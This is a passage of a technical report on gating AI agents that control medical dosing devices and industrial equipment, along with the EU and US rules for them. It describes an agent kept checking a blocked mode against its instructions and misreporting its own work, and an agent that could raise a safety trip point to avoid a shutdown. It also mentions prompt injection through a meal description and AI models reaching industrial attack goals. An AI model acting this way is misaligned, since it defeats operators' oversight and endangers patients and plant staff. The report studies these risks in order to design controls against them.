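The third assumption is less certain than the proof requires. Singh and colleagues set the margins at three standard deviations, but if the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 will exceed them. The fourth assumption is unrealistic for a pump that delivers insulin under the skin, because the insulin takes time to reach the blood. The researchers leave this delay and the sensor's delay to future work. A leak like the one in E04 would also violate the fourth assumption, because most of the insulin would never reach the blood.

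In 300 simulations based on the same three-part model, glucose always stayed within the limits. Singh and colleagues then tested the controller on six virtual patients in a more realistic simulator with 13 changing quantities. On a day with three meals, glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 6.6% of the time, or about 95 minutes, and never fell below 70 mg/dL. These are good results for a controller given no advance information about the meals, but they show that the proof does not hold in the more realistic simulator.

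### Hospital infusion pumps

Hospitals have used automatic dose limits for years, so their infusion pumps offer useful evidence about how people respond to a gate. A smart infusion pump contains a drug library, a list of medicines with their standard concentrations and dose limits. When a nurse programs an infusion, the pump compares it with the library. The nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but a hard limit forces the nurse to change the dose or stop using the library's checks.

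Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. They also counted a third type of alert, which warns of a large change in an infusion's rate.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions checked | Share overridden | Share of all reprogramming after alerts |
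|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override not possible | 68.0% |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large rate change | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

Nurses overrode nearly all the alerts they could. Many of those overrides may have been correct, for example because a doctor had ordered a gradual increase. The data do not show how many patients were harmed. Souza and colleagues count every hard-limit alert as a "good catch", although some may have blocked doses that the patient needed.

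*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reports on more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit. Staff overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum. Hard maximums stopped 160 attempts, including one at 29 times the limit. The researchers examined 20 of these attempts and found that 15 were real discrepancies. The other five may have been attempts to fill the tubing quickly by setting a high rate, because the normal procedure took an hour.

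Staff could also avoid the limits altogether. About 13% of infusion starts in the newborn unit used a basic mode without the library's dose checks, partly because the library did not include all the fluids that nurses needed. In the Baxter study, the figure was 4% of infusions. Only 60% of the medicines and fluids in the newborn unit's library had a hard maximum.

For each action, the pumps recorded the patient, drug, rate and time, but a data transmission problem during a system update left gaps in the records from August to December 2015. An AI agent's audit log could lose records in the same way, without anyone tampering with it.

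It seems better to give an agent hard limits and to ask a person only about the few doses where their judgment could change the decision. The agent's gate should not copy the soft limit, because an agent that can dismiss a warning itself can still give the dose. If every warning goes to a nurse instead, the hospital figures suggest that the nurse will approve almost all of them.

Setting those limits takes testing. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined reported errors in a newborn unit before choosing soft limits for its pumps. It then tested the pumps by programming them with rates that were two, five and ten times too high, and with rates meant for other drugs. Developers could test an agent's gate the same way, using both the agent's mistakes in simulation and the mistakes nurses make.

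### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Automated systems also control anaesthetic drugs during surgery. A monitor estimates the depth of anaesthesia from the patient's brain activity, and an algorithm adjusts the infusion of a drug such as propofol. *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, a randomized trial with 120 children aged one to six, found that the automated system kept patients at an adequate depth for more of the time than anaesthesiologists did by hand, and adjusted the propofol more often.

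Automated dosing has not always done better than manual care. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* reports a trial that automated the delivery of an opioid painkiller during burn surgery. Depth of anaesthesia was on target 37% of the time with automation and 43% with standard care, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Propofol acts within about a minute and wears off quickly, so the system can soon measure the effect of each adjustment. An anaesthesiologist is also in the room and can stop the infusion, support the patient's breathing or check whether the drug is reaching the vein. An insulin agent working overnight has neither advantage, because its last dose may still be acting hours later and the only person who could notice a leak may be asleep.

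## Applying the controls to industrial equipment

A chemical plant has several layers of control before anyone adds an agent. Some keep the process steady, some help operators respond to faults, and one shuts the plant down if the others fail. Engineers who add an agent must decide which of these layers it can read and which it can command.

### The layers of a plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a hypothetical plant with typical layers that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the acetone from the leftover isopropanol.

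| Layer | Task | In the simulated plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, valves and pumps | Measure and change the process | A valve sets the flow of cooling water to the condenser |
| Basic control | Keeps each measurement near its target, called a setpoint | Eight automatic control loops |
| Supervisory control | Shows operators the plant's state and passes on their commands | 22 alarms, with commands to change setpoints or start standby pumps |
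| Safety instrumented system | Brings the plant to its safe state | 11 independent safety functions |

PLCs usually provide the basic control in a factory. Large chemical plants often use a distributed control system, which spreads the same work over many linked controllers.

A fault in the condenser shows how the layers work together. Vapour rises to the top of the column, where the condenser cools it into liquid. In normal operation, 80 kilomoles an hour of this liquid return to the column and 73.2 leave as product, so the condenser handles 153.2 in total. (A kilomole is a fixed number of molecules.) The pressure at the top changes at the rate

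dP/dt = (vapour arriving − vapour condensed) / C,

where C is the amount of extra vapour that raises the pressure by one unit.

Suppose a fault limits the condenser to 120 kilomoles of vapour an hour. The excess then builds up at 33.2 kilomoles an hour, and the pressure rises. Basic control can open the cooling-water valve further, but only until it is fully open. An operator can reduce the steam that boils the liquid, so that less vapour reaches the condenser. If nobody does this in time, the safety system shuts the plant down.

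### Where an agent fits

An agent can most plausibly help with the operator's part of this work. It could interpret the alarms, work out that the condenser is failing and propose a lower steam flow, while basic control keeps making the rapid adjustments.

Language models are poorly suited to those rapid adjustments. Vyas and Mercangöz report that a model performed similarly to a conventional controller in the two-heater experiments described earlier, but in their results GPT-3.5 had an average temperature error of 1.03 on the physical heaters, compared with 0.76 for the conventional controller. The gap was wider in simulation, with errors of 0.62 and 0.21. In one example, a model predicted that a heater would reach 309.5 kelvin after 30 seconds, but the correct answer was 306.2. Newer models would probably do better, but a conventional controller already does this job cheaply and within milliseconds.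 Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that agents could begin as advisers on non-critical decisions.

The agent should not have write access to the safety instrumented system. An agent instructed to keep the plant running could avoid a shutdown by reducing the steam, but it could also raise the pressure at which the safety system acts. Raising that limit would prevent the shutdown but could let the column rupture. Write access would also give the control and safety layers a shared cause of failure, so calculations that treat them as independent would no longer hold. If the agent needs to know how close the plant is to a shutdown, a one-way data connection from the safety system can provide that information.

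In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Those controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the switch in the position that allowed it. The attack was discovered after some of the controllers detected a fault and shut down the process.

### An agent that runs a deposition machine

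The September 2026 study by Penkov and colleagues shows how these controls worked on real equipment. Their machine uses sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a solid source and the atoms settle on a surface. The agent had to make X-ray mirrors consisting of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Each pair had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, a distance called the period.

Several devices share control of the machine. A PLC runs the vacuum system, which the workstation can read but not command. Separate motor controllers time the shutter that exposes the mirror to each material, because a Windows workstation can't keep time accurately enough. The agent worked at a level above these devices, writing recipes in the machine's recipe language and submitting them through 17 tools in three tiers.

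| Tier | Tools added | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 12 | Inspecting the machine, its alarms, its logs and past runs |
| Recipe | 4 | Validating, uploading, starting and aborting recipes |
| Manual | 1 | Commanding a device directly |

Each tier includes the ones above it in the table. The agent had a Recipe key, so it could command devices only through a recipe. Five mechanisms in the control software enforced this:

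- The server that accepts agents does not start without a licence for that feature.
- Every agent needs a key, which carries one of the three tiers.
- The installation can set a ceiling that lowers the tier of every key.
- The software checks each command against the key's tier before it reaches the hardware.
- The machine's interlocks apply to the agent's commands in the same way as to commands from the operator's panel.

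The ceiling is a simple form of permission narrowing. A key's effective tier is the lower of its own tier and the ceiling, so if the installation disallows manual commands, a Manual key works only as a Recipe key.

Penkov and colleagues also prevented the agent from improving its score by altering measurements or copying an earlier recipe. People entered every measurement that counted towards the score, and the agent's account in the laboratory's electronic notebook could read and write only one project.

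### From a 20% error to less than 1%

The agent had to decide how long to expose the mirror to each material. It received deposition rates from the laboratory's records and calculated

time = thickness / rate.

For carbon, this was 5.377 / 0.0403, or about 133.4 seconds. For ruthenium, it was 1.473 / 0.04711, or about 31.3 seconds.

The arithmetic was right, but the recorded carbon rate was not. Carbon built up about 30% faster than the records indicated, and the first two mirrors had periods about 20% too long. They differed from each other by only 0.8%, so the error was systematic and the agent could correct for it. From the X-ray measurements, it estimated new rates and a delay of 6.07 seconds before each layer began to grow:

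time = thickness / rate + 6.07.

This gave 103.55 seconds at the new carbon rate of 0.05516 nanometres per second. The agent adjusted the times again after measuring the third mirror.

| Mirror | Carbon time | Ruthenium time | Period | Difference from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133.4 s | 31.3 s | 8.254 nm | 20.5% |
| 2 | 133.4 s | 31.3 s | 8.191 nm | 19.6% |
| 3 | 103.6 s | 37.3 s | 6.695 nm | 2.26% |
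| 4 | 103.0 s | 43.3 s | 6.796 nm | 0.79% |

The last two mirrors, at 2.26% and 0.79%, met the 3% limit that the researchers had set before making any of them. The improvement from 20% to 2.26% is convincing. The further improvement to 0.79% may be partly luck, because three earlier runs in this laboratory with identical timings had varied by 1.7%.

### What the safety layer stopped and missed

The safety layer limited the agent. Its key did not allow direct device commands, so the agent diagnosed problems by writing short test recipes. The control software also rejected three uploads while the machine was in local mode, which blocks remote commands. The agent's instructions were to stop in this situation, but it kept checking whether the mode had changed. The uploads remained blocked despite these checks.

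Three failures passed every check.

| Failure | Why the checks missed it | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine completed a full run with nothing in the holder | No sensor detects whether a mirror blank is present | A thickness measurement the same day |
| The first two mirrors had periods about 20% too long | The safety layer has no model of how the film grows | X-ray measurements made outside the laboratory |
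| The ruthenium base layer was about 13.1 nanometres thick instead of 19.7 | The same | The same X-ray measurements |

In one failure, an operator had forgotten to load the blank. The agent could not have known this, and a log of its commands would have shown a normal run. A sensor on the holder could have prevented this failure, but detecting the other two required measuring the finished mirror. The agent could have had the measurements for the base layer earlier. It kept the old deposition time even after one measurement, and later three, indicated that the layer was too thin.

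Penkov also found that the machine's configuration had swapped the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves. No check could have detected this error. The emulator, a software copy of the machine, used the same configuration, so a recipe could work in the emulator and open the wrong gas valve on the real machine. He corrected the labels before the agent's runs in the real chamber.

### Sixteen defects and four hazards

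The runs exposed 16 defects, most of them in the software around the agent. They fall into five groups.

| Group | Number | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking recipes | 4 | The validator misread punctuation in comments and did not check parameter names; the language guide gave the wrong argument for the shutter; one validation request never finished |
| Running the machine | 5 | A brief surge of gas satisfied a pressure check; the first pressure setting after a run had no effect; the emulator modelled a valve wrongly; a pause after a fault closed no valves and stopped no gas; a cleaning recipe left a gas inlet open |
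| Information for the agent | 4 | Power-supply readings and notebook text were out of date; the agent's software saved a long reply in a file that the agent could not open; nothing detected the empty holder |
| Records | 2 | Some uploaded files did not appear under any notebook entry; runs started by the agent lacked a signed record of their conditions |
| The agent's own process | 1 | It ended during a run because its login had expired |

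Thirteen of these were still open when the experiments ended. The pause that leaves gas flowing may be the most worrying for other equipment, because a designer could easily assume that a paused machine is in its safe state. The out-of-date power readings had a more immediate effect, because the agent could not see that the supplies were delivering no voltage. A person at the machine noticed that there was no plasma.

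The pressure fault paused five runs in a row. Each time, the agent read the log and the machine's status, then retried successfully. Retrying was reasonable here, but the Therac-25's operators had also learned to continue after frequent faults. A gate should limit retries and report recurring faults.

Penkov and colleagues attribute none of the 16 defects to the agent, but their list excludes the agent's bad decisions. They describe those separately, including its failure to correct the base layer and its inaccurate reports of what it had done.

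They also describe four hazards that could affect any hardware interface for agents:

- "Accepted" does not mean "done", as described earlier.
- A lost connection leaves the result of a command unknown, so the software repeats only requests to read data after reconnecting.
- Failures can be silent or slow. A message waiting for an operator's answer can even survive an abort and delay the shutdown until someone dismisses it.
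- Information can be out of date or missing without warning. Old alarms stay on the active list until an operator resets them, and a missing key looks the same to the agent as a server that is switched off.

The study covers one chamber, one pair of materials and four scored mirrors. The researchers planned to compare the agent's recipe with one written by a person in the same language, but never made the mirror for that comparison. Nobody tried to defeat the safety layer. Penkov owns APS Technology, which sells the control software and the electronic notebook, and another author is a director of the company that built the machine. They disclose these interests, and the list of defects suggests that they did not hide the product's faults, but an independent test would still be valuable.

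### Recovery plans tested in simulation

In a process plant, measuring the result the next day may be too late. Several designs therefore test an agent's plan in a simulation of the plant, often called a digital twin, before the agent can act on it. If the plan fails the test, the agent receives the reasons and tries again.

Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, tried this on simulated mixing tanks with a clogged pipe. The correct response was to increase the pump's power. GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions when given a plain-text description of the plant, but only 12 when given the plant's simulation code. In the proposed design, a safety system takes over if no plan passes, but the published pseudocode sends the last rejected action to the plant, as the fallback in the heater experiments did.

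A later version hands control to a fallback when time or retries run out. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested it on five faults in the mixing tanks and three in a simulated chemical reactor, with ten runs for each combination of fault and model.

| Simulated equipment | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | 50 of 50 runs succeeded | 41 of 50 |
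| Reactor | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The paper gives totals of 60 of 60 and 51 of 60 for the tanks, which probably include ten runs without a fault. In the reactor tests, a run that ended with the fallback in control counted as a failure, so the failures do not mean the reactor became unsafe.

Retries helped with occasional mistakes but not with repeated misunderstandings. When the reactor's cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and feedback did not correct any of the other six. In the mixing tanks, it never left out a necessary device, but it often switched on a damaged pump. A gate could prevent this by allowing only the devices the chosen recovery plan needs.

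Runs took about 30 to 55 seconds on average, which may be acceptable for a slow process. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation can test a plan only against faults that engineers have modelled. The simulation can also contain the same errors as the real plant, as the emulator with the swapped valve labels did.

### Comparing ways to validate a plan

OperAItor uses an acetone plant built to compare validation methods directly. Vyas and Mercangöz tested four language models on 20 fault scenarios. Some tests checked only whether the plant could execute the agent's action. In others, a language model judged the action, a digital twin simulated it, or fixed rules checked whether the evidence, the agent's authority and the operating procedures supported it. A fifth method combined the rules with a prediction of the action's consequences.

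Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, at an estimated cost of $399,000. With validation, agents that used GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B reduced this to between five and eight stops and recovered between $209,000 and $265,000, roughly half to two-thirds of the loss. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could have prevented a stop, so five stops is close to the best result single actions could achieve.

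The choice of validator mattered most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops without validation. Fixed rules reduced that to seven, but using a language model as judge made the result slightly worse, with 15 stops. A rule that checks whether a standby pump is available doesn't depend on either model's judgment.

In these tests, the digital twin used exactly the same equations as the simulated plant. A real plant's twin would be less accurate, because pipes foul and sensors drift. The scoring treats every stop as a loss, even though stopping is sometimes the right outcome, so it is important that the agents could not bypass the 11 safety functions to improve their scores.

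### Typed-plan firewalls

A gate can check a typed plan more reliably than one written in ordinary prose. In a typed plan, each step has fixed fields with a limited set of values. To switch from a failed pump, P-201A, to P-201B, for example, an agent might submit the action START, the equipment P-201B and the precondition that P-201A has stopped. A typed-plan firewall is a gate that accepts only typed plans and checks every field.

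For this request, the firewall could confirm that P-201B exists, that it is a pump, that the agent may start it and that P-201A has stopped. If the agent requested START for a storage tank, the firewall would reject the plan without running a simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz cite related work by Schall (2026), which checks proposed actions against operating limits and diagrams of how a plant's pipes and instruments connect.

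*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to the order of actions. It represents the process as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark the current conditions and each action needs certain tokens before it can occur. Suppose that starting a pump requires one token for "inlet valve open" and another for "pump stopped". If the valve is closed, the first token is missing, so the gate refuses the request however the agent words it. The gate reports the refusal to the agent, which can then plan to open the valve first.

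The resulting guarantee covers which actions occur, in what order and how often. It does not stop an attacker from taking over the language model or a person from approving something malicious. If the net permits "change steam flow" but does not represent the amount, another check has to keep the amount within limits.

*ADMITBench* (2026) sets out a sequence of checks for AI advice in industrial plants. The first checks include whether the agent has the authority, whether the action follows procedure and whether anyone can reverse it. A later check covers the physical consequences. The system ranks the remaining actions by usefulness only after these checks, so a large expected benefit cannot outweigh a failed safety check.

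The framework also lets an agent's authority shrink during an incident. An agent might normally be allowed to reduce the steam flow by itself, within limits. If the column's pressure sensor became unreliable, the same action could require an operator's approval. This seems better than a fixed level of authority, because an agent's information is most likely to be wrong during a fault.

### Assistants that program controllers

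The gates described so far check commands, but an agent that writes PLC programs can change how the controller responds to every later command. A new program could remove an interlock that the gate's designers relied on.

*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) divides such an assistant's access into four levels. At the first level, the assistant only gives advice. At the second, it writes code on request. At the third, an engineer has to start the compiler, and at the fourth, an engineer has to confirm the transfer to the PLC. A person has to act before each step that affects the equipment, whereas the agent in the deposition system could start any valid recipe its key allowed.

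The researchers demonstrated the assistant on a small machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs. In their example, it produced code that compiled, and the engineer loaded the code onto the PLC. Besides giving the assistant a list of signals, the researchers had to explain where the discs were stored, which way the conveyor moved and what the sensors meant.

There are no measured success rates yet, but Kersting and Benndorf report that an earlier system, Agents4PLC, produced verifiable code for 68% of easy tasks and 42.3% of medium ones. A program that compiles can still push the wrong disc off the belt, so an engineer who clicks "deploy" after a successful compilation may be approving a faulty program. It would be safer to require a test on a simulated or disconnected machine first, and to keep safety interlocks in a part of the controller that the assistant cannot change.

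In the demonstration, the engineer also chose to clear the PLC's stored variables during deployment. On a conveyor that uses version numbers to reject stale commands, clearing them could reset the version counter, so the gate would have to discard any commands still waiting.

### Making the gate the only route

None of these gates helps if the agent can reach the equipment another way. Many industrial protocols do not verify who sent a command, so a program that can connect to a programmable logic controller (PLC) can often control it. The plant's network therefore has to block the agent from connecting to PLCs except through the gates.

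Engineers usually divide an industrial network into zones and allow only specified connections between them. The agent's server should be in a zone that has no direct connection to the controllers. The gate can sit between the two zones and hold the only credentials that the agent's commands can use. Operators still need their own route to the controllers, so the agent must not be able to read their passwords or use their workstations. Maintenance laptops and suppliers' remote connections need the same protection because they often bypass the normal route.

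*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an air-drying system, built from commercial equipment, in which an agent makes all its changes through a single software route. The software limits the value of each setpoint, the size of each change and the total change per hour, and it requires a wait between changes. Like the cumulative budgets described earlier, the hourly limit stops many small changes from adding up to a large one. After writing a new value, the software reads it back, which helps detect commands that were accepted but not carried out. It records both accepted and refused commands.

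Operators of this system can also change setpoints through a web page on the server that hosts its AI assistant. The limits on the agent would therefore be largely ineffective if it could log in to that page as an operator.

These barriers also have to withstand capable attackers. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an October 2026 laboratory result in which AI models achieved all eight attack goals against an industrial test network.

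A local control switch lets people at the machine block remote commands. Before clearing a jammed conveyor, a technician turns the switch to "local", and the PLC then ignores commands from the agent, the gate and the control room. The switch should be physical and connected to the PLC, because an agent might be able to change a software setting. The PLC should also discard commands that arrive in local mode, or the conveyor could start as soon as the technician turns the switch back. The switch does not replace locking off the power when someone has to reach into the machine.

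### Official advice on oversight and fallback

In joint guidance published in December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advised that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. This fits the division described above, in which an agent may propose a lower steam flow but cannot change the pressure at which the safety system acts. The guidance is advisory, and binding duties come from separate laws.

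The agencies also want people to remain responsible for safety and to oversee the AI system's decisions. An operator can oversee those decisions only with enough time and with information that is independent of the agent. If the condenser is failing and the agent proposes reducing the steam, the operator needs to see the column's pressure and the time left before a shutdown, as well as the agent's explanation. If the screen shows only the explanation, the operator's approval adds little protection.

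The guidance recommends designing AI systems so that they can fail without disrupting critical operations, and including AI failures in incident response plans. It also warns that staff may lose manual skills if they depend on AI. If an agent handles every condenser fault for two years, the plant could have operators who have never handled one. They would have to take over when the agent failed, probably during an unusual fault. Regular shifts or simulator exercises without the agent would keep manual skills in use.

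## The EU AI Act and the law on medical dosing devices

CISA's guidance is advice, but a company that sells an insulin pump has to obey binding law. In the European Union, both the AI Act of 2024, which covers AI systems in general, and the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 apply. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the pump as a medical device.

Suppose a company sells an insulin pump with a fixed dosing algorithm in both markets and wants to replace the algorithm with a language-model agent. A gate would check every dose, as in the earlier examples. The company's legal duties would change even though the pump and the insulin would stay the same.

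### When a dosing agent counts as high-risk

The AI Act applies to a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (quoted from the copy of the Act in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The old algorithm may not meet this definition, because the Act's introduction excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A language model clearly does, so replacing the algorithm with one could bring the pump under the Act for the first time.

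The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body to assess the device. A notified body is an independent organization that a government has authorized to assess products.

The MDR sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III. MDCG (2025), a set of non-binding answers from the EU's AI Board and its coordination group of device regulators, states that classes IIa, IIb and III all meet the second condition. The MDR names closed-loop systems as an example of class III, so an agent that reads glucose and commands a pump would be high-risk. The same answers treat a device that a hospital builds for its own use as not high-risk, because no notified body assesses it. A hospital's own dosing agent could therefore avoid duties that a commercial one has to meet.

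A 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or performance. The exclusion would not help the company, because AI whose failure would endanger health still counts as a safety component. An assistant that only keeps a food diary might be exempt, but not if the pump calculates doses from the diary.

The Act exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It therefore does not cover simulator studies such as DiabAgent.

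### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already covers them |
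| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products listed in Annex I, including medical devices |

The Act's duties for the pump apply from August 2, 2028, but exactly what they will be is not settled. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including those on logging, human oversight and robustness, where product law gives at least equal protection. Article 26 is outside that range, so a hospital that uses the agent would still have its duties under that article.

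The Omnibus moved machinery further from the AI Act but left medical devices under the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the MDR and amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which could move medical devices further from the Act too.

### Does Article 12 require tamper-evident logs?

Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page that reproduces the law, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people do three things:

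- identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- monitor the product after it goes on sale
- monitor the system while an organization is using it.

The Act does not list the data that a dosing log must contain, as aai-institute's guide *Record-keeping* notes. The company would have to work out which events to log for these purposes. For an insulin dose, the audit record described earlier would be an obvious starting point.

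Some vendors read Article 12 as requiring more than its text states. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents "immutable audit traces", hash chains and Merkle trees as its product's way of meeting the requirement. A developer's post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), reports that most law firm guidance recommends tamper-evident logs. The Omnibus has since replaced the August 2 date.

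Article 12 does not mention tampering, hashes or signatures, so its wording does not support the claim that it requires tamper-evident logs. An ordinary file could comply if the pump wrote to it automatically and the entries served the article's three purposes.

A better argument for protecting the log rests on Articles 12 and 15. Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that someone can secretly rewrite is unreliable for tracing a fatal dose. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's behaviour. If the gate calculates insulin on board from the log, changing an entry could change the next dose. A notified body could reasonably ask how the company prevents this. But the company could answer with access controls or a copy on a separate server, so neither article makes a hash chain compulsory.

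### Who keeps the logs

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

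Someone who uses a pump privately is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The duty to keep logs therefore depends on where the pump is and where its records go.

| Situation | Who must keep the logs |
|---|---|
| The pump is on a ward and its records go to the hospital's server | The hospital, as deployer |
| The pump is at home and uploads its records to the company | The company, as provider |
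| The pump is at home and its records stay on the device | Possibly nobody |

In the last case, the company designed the log but may have no access to it, and the patient has no duty under Article 26. Regular uploads would give the company the log but would somewhat reduce the patient's privacy.

Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for a dispute about an injury. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. That risk seems a stronger reason than Article 12 to keep reliable logs for years.

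Article 26 also requires a hospital to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and monitor the agent. If the hospital has reason to think that the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider.

### Human oversight and fail-safe plans

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and override its output. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. They need a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

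For an insulin pump, that state is usually the programmed background rate, so the company should provide separate controls for turning off the agent and suspending the pump.

Article 14 requires human oversight measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It does not require a person to approve every dose. A pump that calculates a dose every five minutes makes 288 calculations a day, many of them while its user is asleep. Firm dose limits and an alarm that wakes the user would provide better oversight than asking the user to approve each dose.

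Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with people and other systems. Under the article, redundancy can provide this resilience and "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the Act does not literally require a fallback controller. But the company would probably struggle to justify a pump without one, because a lost connection is an ordinary fault and the pump could return to the background rate when it happens.

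The cybersecurity requirement extends to inputs that attackers design to mislead a model. For the agent, this could include a meal description with a hidden instruction to increase the dose. The Omnibus lets some products meet this requirement by complying with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That law excludes devices regulated under the MDR, so the pump's maker cannot use this option.

### What the Medical Device Regulation adds

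The European Union's rules about doses are in *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR, rather than in the AI Act. A device that supplies a substance must let people set the amount and must maintain it accurately enough for safety. It must also have a means of preventing or indicating dangerous errors in the amount delivered. This requirement covers too little insulin as well as too much, so the company would have to consider leaks like the one in case E04.

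The MDR also sets an order for controlling risks. The manufacturer must first remove or reduce them through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms for those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. If the agent might request 20 units, the company must first consider a limit in the gate or the pump's firmware. It cannot just tell patients to check the agent's doses if it could have built in that limit.

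Gathering clinical evidence would probably be the largest task. Class III devices generally need a clinical investigation, which means a study with people, so the simulated patients in DiabAgent would not be enough. In March 2026, the Commission expanded a list of devices exempt from this requirement, according to IPN's *Delegated act expands list of implantable & Class III devices*. The exemptions are for established technologies with stable designs and a long record of use, which a language-model agent does not have.

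After the pump goes on sale, the company must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The AI Act also requires incident reports, but for medical devices it requires them only for breaches of fundamental rights, so an overdose would be reported under the MDR.

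A notified body must review the company's quality management and technical documentation before a class III device goes on sale. From August 2028, that review will also cover the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus sets out codes for the types of AI that a notified body may assess. One covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". A dosing agent built on a language model could plausibly fit either, so the company should ask which code applies before choosing a notified body.

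### The US rules for controllers and pumps

The FDA regulates automated insulin delivery as a set of separate devices that work together. Its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers the software that calculates doses and commands a pump. Its *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that accept such commands. These rules are sections 862.1356 and 880.5730, respectively, of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Both place the devices in class II, the middle of three US risk classes, and set binding requirements called special controls.

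| Subject | Controller | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds | The same, and the label must state the minimum and maximum background rates and boluses |
| Lost communication | Must maintain safe therapy during an interruption and after reconnection | The same, for example by returning to a safe programmed rate |
| Events to record | Commands and confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and responses to them, and connection changes | The same, and all drug delivery |
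| Keeping records | Accessible for an "adequate period" | The same |

Neither rule sets a maximum dose. The manufacturer chooses the limits and must show that every hazard has an adequate control and that each control works in the final design.

If the Omnipod 5, a commercial system, goes 20 minutes without sensor readings, it delivers no more than the programmed background insulin until a valid reading arrives, according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance documents. The FDA cleared a version of its algorithm under the controller rule in December, just under six months after receiving the application (FDA, 2025).

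The required records would only partly help investigators of an agent's mistake. In case E04, they would show which boluses the agent requested and which the pump delivered or refused. They would not have to include the glucose readings, the model's version or the agent's belief that the girl had eaten. The required lists of records are minimums, so the company could add these. The rules also don't mention tamper evidence, although they require secure authentication between the controller and the pump.

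The controller rule could also limit an agent's usefulness, because it allows glucose data only from a cleared type of continuous sensor unless FDA accepts another source. A company that wanted its agent to use fingerstick results, as in case F06, would need to raise this with FDA.

### Binding rules, guidance and standards

FDA also publishes guidance, which describes its current thinking and doesn't bind companies. In guidance on infusion pumps, for example, FDA (2014) recommends a safety assurance case, a structured argument that a pump is safe, with evidence for each step. A company may use another method if that method satisfies the law.

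| Subject | Binding law | Guidance or voluntary standard |
|---|---|---|
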